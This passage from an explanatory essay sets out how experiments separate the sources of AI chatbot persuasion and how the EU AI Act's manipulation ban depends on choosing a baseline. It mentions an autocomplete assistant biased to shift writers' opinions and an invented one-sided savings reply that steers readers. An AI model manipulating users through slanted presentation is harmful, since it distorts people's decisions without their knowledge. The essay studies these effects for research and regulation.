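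Researchers could quiz both groups to see what they had understood. Before the experiment, they could test the list on other readers and rewrite it until those readers understand it as well as the full reply. Removing everyone who failed the quiz instead would be a mistake, because the people left in the two groups might differ in patience or interest.

The list also has implicatures. It gives three conditions for Account B and none for Account A, so its readers may draw the same false conclusion as readers of the full reply. To test this, a fourth group could read the list with a note that it doesn't cover Account A's conditions. The note would cancel the implicature without asserting that the conditions exist. If this group averaged 51, only 1 of the 4 points would come from the claims themselves. But the note might make people suspicious, and no format is completely neutral. Readers may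 assume, for example, that the first item on a list is the most important.

The claims and the tone may also strengthen each other, which makes their effects harder to separate. Suppose another group reads only a vague warning to be careful with Account B, without any facts, and averages 53. The tone then adds 3 points by itself but 7 when the claims are present. The claims add 4 points by themselves, but the two together add 11, so 4 points come from the combination. This is plausible because a warning means more to someone who can see what it is about.

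When Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed the evidence from their conspiracy dialogues, most of the effect disappeared. But that doesn't show that a list of the same claims on its own would have produced the part that was lost.

The experiment would also need many participants. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could easily shift the difference between two groups of 1,000 by nearly 2 points in either direction. With 100 people per group, it could shift the difference by 5 or 6 points, which is more than the effect of the bare claims.

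The most accurate way to report such a result is to name the comparison, as in "the full reply moved people 7 points further than this list". In the autocomplete experiment on standardized testing, for example, suggestions moved writers further than a list of the AI's arguments did.

### The same words from a different speaker

Researchers can also keep the wording the same and change who people think wrote it. If a message influences readers more when they think an AI wrote it than when they think a person did, the wording can't explain the difference.

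Lu, Tormala and colleagues found that people were more receptive to a message opposing their views when they thought an AI had written it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* People considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human. However, people can be willing to listen to the other side without changing their minds.

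*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants had a live conversation about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

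In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in its code. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with it, and so became more open to its side. Being persuaded could also partly explain why people didn't argue, since someone who finds an argument convincing has less reason to object to it.

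The text of such a conversation can also differ between people. The model responds to what each person writes, so people who object less will get fewer rebuttals. Only a fixed message or a scripted chat ensures that everyone reads the same words.

In contrast, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in how much GPT-4o changed people's beliefs when it was introduced as an AI and when it was introduced as an expert. Each of the 955 participants held either a conspiracy belief or some other belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by about 5.

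The expert label didn't convince everyone. In comments afterwards, 45% of those who saw it clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. But those who thought they had talked to a human changed their beliefs about as much as those who suspected an AI. More people also dropped out under the expert label (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their beliefs.

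A further analysis favoured a statistical model with no effect of label or conversational style by more than 500,000 to 1. The rival model had six additional terms, so the odds are only roughly 9 to 1 per term. Judging by the precision of the study's other estimates, a difference of a couple of points between the labels could have gone unnoticed.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Tomaino's. Tomaino compared the AI with an ordinary participant, whom people may feel free to contradict, whereas Boissin and colleagues compared it with an expert, to whom people may defer. The topics also differed. When to exercise is largely a matter of taste, while facts seem to have produced most of the drop in belief in conspiracy theories. Boissin and colleagues didn't measure counterarguing directly. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but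 didn't clearly differ in how often they used the connecting words typical of arguments.

A more recent experiment is harder to reconcile with both studies. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people in the UK and the US with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each person believed, except in a control group, which talked about the fire department. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People considered the supposed human more neutral, but the two groups didn't clearly differ in how much they argued back in their heads.

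The gap of 6 points may be too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people from the human group who doubted that they were talking to a human, and made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. The people who remained may have been more trusting, and trusting people may be easier to persuade. The study's figures imply that 182 people remained in the human group. If the 87 hadn't changed their beliefs at all, which is a pessimistic assumption, the average fall in that group would have been about 9 points, and the gap would have shrunk to less than 2 points.

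Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, which matters to them personally, and that attitudes to chatbots had worsened since the experiment by Boissin and colleagues. Either explanation would mean that the effect of believing a speaker is an AI varies. It depends on who the alternative speaker is, what the conversation is about, and what people think of AI at the time.

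A difference in how much two speakers persuade people also doesn't by itself show an effect beyond assertion, because someone who trusts a journalist more than a chatbot may just believe more of the journalist's claims. To check, researchers would have to ask people which claims they accepted, as well as what they concluded on the main question.

### Guesses, self-reports, time and other people

People who have just heard a chatbot argue against their view can guess why researchers are asking about it, and may give the answer they think the researchers want. Comparing them with a control group that talked about cats doesn't solve the problem, because the control group has no such clue. Researchers can ask the question later in a survey that seems unrelated, or record what people do, although actions don't always follow opinions. They can also randomly tell some participants that they expect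 beliefs to get stronger and others that they expect beliefs to get weaker. If participants answer similarly whichever they were told, guessing probably doesn't affect the results much.

People are also poor judges of whether something has influenced them. Most users of the biased autocomplete assistant said it hadn't influenced them, even though their opinions had moved. But self-reports aren't always wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two messages about a chatbot's political bias rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and it did persuade them less. However, such a message might lower the ratings even if it didn't change how easily anyone was persuaded. Researchers should measure influence by comparing randomly assigned groups, and use self-reports to find out what people noticed.

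A single survey right after the conversation can't show how long an effect lasts, which varies widely. Nieman Lab reports on experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo reduced conspiracy beliefs among 2,190 Americans by an average of 20%, with no sign of fading after two months. But the AI's effect on British policy views had almost disappeared after five to ten months. Researchers can address this by surveying people several times and checking whether those who keep answering differ from those who stop.

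Experiments also tend to miss effects on people who never used the chatbot. If a participant warns a sister about Account B and the sister is in the control group, the two groups' answers become more alike and the measured effect shrinks. If she isn't in the study, nobody counts the effect on her. Ballot and colleagues point out that changes in belief could spread through social networks this way. To detect this, researchers can randomly assign whole households or school classes instead of individuals, and also survey participants' friends and relatives.

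### The EU AI Act's test

In the European Union, the counterfactual problem is also a legal one. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to make a choice they "would not have otherwise taken" and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

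The word "otherwise" implies a comparison with some baseline, but Tappin could find none in the Act or the accompanying guidelines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* hint at two different ones. A passage on manipulation refers to decisions that people would not normally have made without the manipulative techniques, so the baseline is the same chatbot without those techniques. A passage on deception refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the interaction with the AI system, so the baseline is no conversation at all.

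In the invented savings experiment, the two baselines lead to opposite conclusions. The reply seems to have distorted people's decisions, because 15 fewer in every hundred would have chosen the worse account without the one-sided presentation. But it seems to have helped when compared with no reply at all, since 10 more would then have chosen that account. A loss of £15 would hardly be a significant harm, but the same problem would arise with advice about a pension.

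Removing only the technique fits the law better than removing the whole conversation. The Commission repeatedly requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, which this comparison isolates. If the whole conversation were removed, the measured effect would include the effects of any accurate information the chatbot gave. The two baselines are sometimes the same. In one of the Commission's examples, a scam chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative, and without the deception that conversation would probably never have happened.

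Even so, a regulator would have to decide what replaces the technique in the baseline version. Listing the three conditions for both accounts, or for neither, could make the savings reply fairer, but people might choose differently after reading each version.

The Commission eases the burden of proof by borrowing from consumer law. Authorities normally need to show only that the technique is likely to distort the decision of an "average" individual in the affected group. Experiments can help because they estimate averages, although the consumer-law test doesn't require proof that a certain percentage of people changed their decision. If a chatbot tailors its manipulation to each user, authorities may instead look at specific individuals, but no experiment can show what a particular person would have done without it.

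A reply can violate the ban on manipulation even if everything it says is true. The Commission cites EU case law under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The ban can also cover manipulative techniques that a model learned in training, even if nobody intended them. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

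No one yet knows how authorities will apply the test to a chatbot. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Member states told the Commission they had too little practical experience to judge how well the Act's bans worked. The report also suggests that the most harmful self-help chatbots could fall under the rules on manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people.

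Much of the enforcement falls to national authorities, and some countries were slow to set them up. As of March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The Act also bans practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, so an inspection under it may not concern manipulation.

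Tappin knew of no major enforcement case as of mid-2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still refers companies to the 2025 guidelines. Until a regulator or court chooses a baseline, a company that wants to test whether its chatbot complies with the law has to guess which control group to use.
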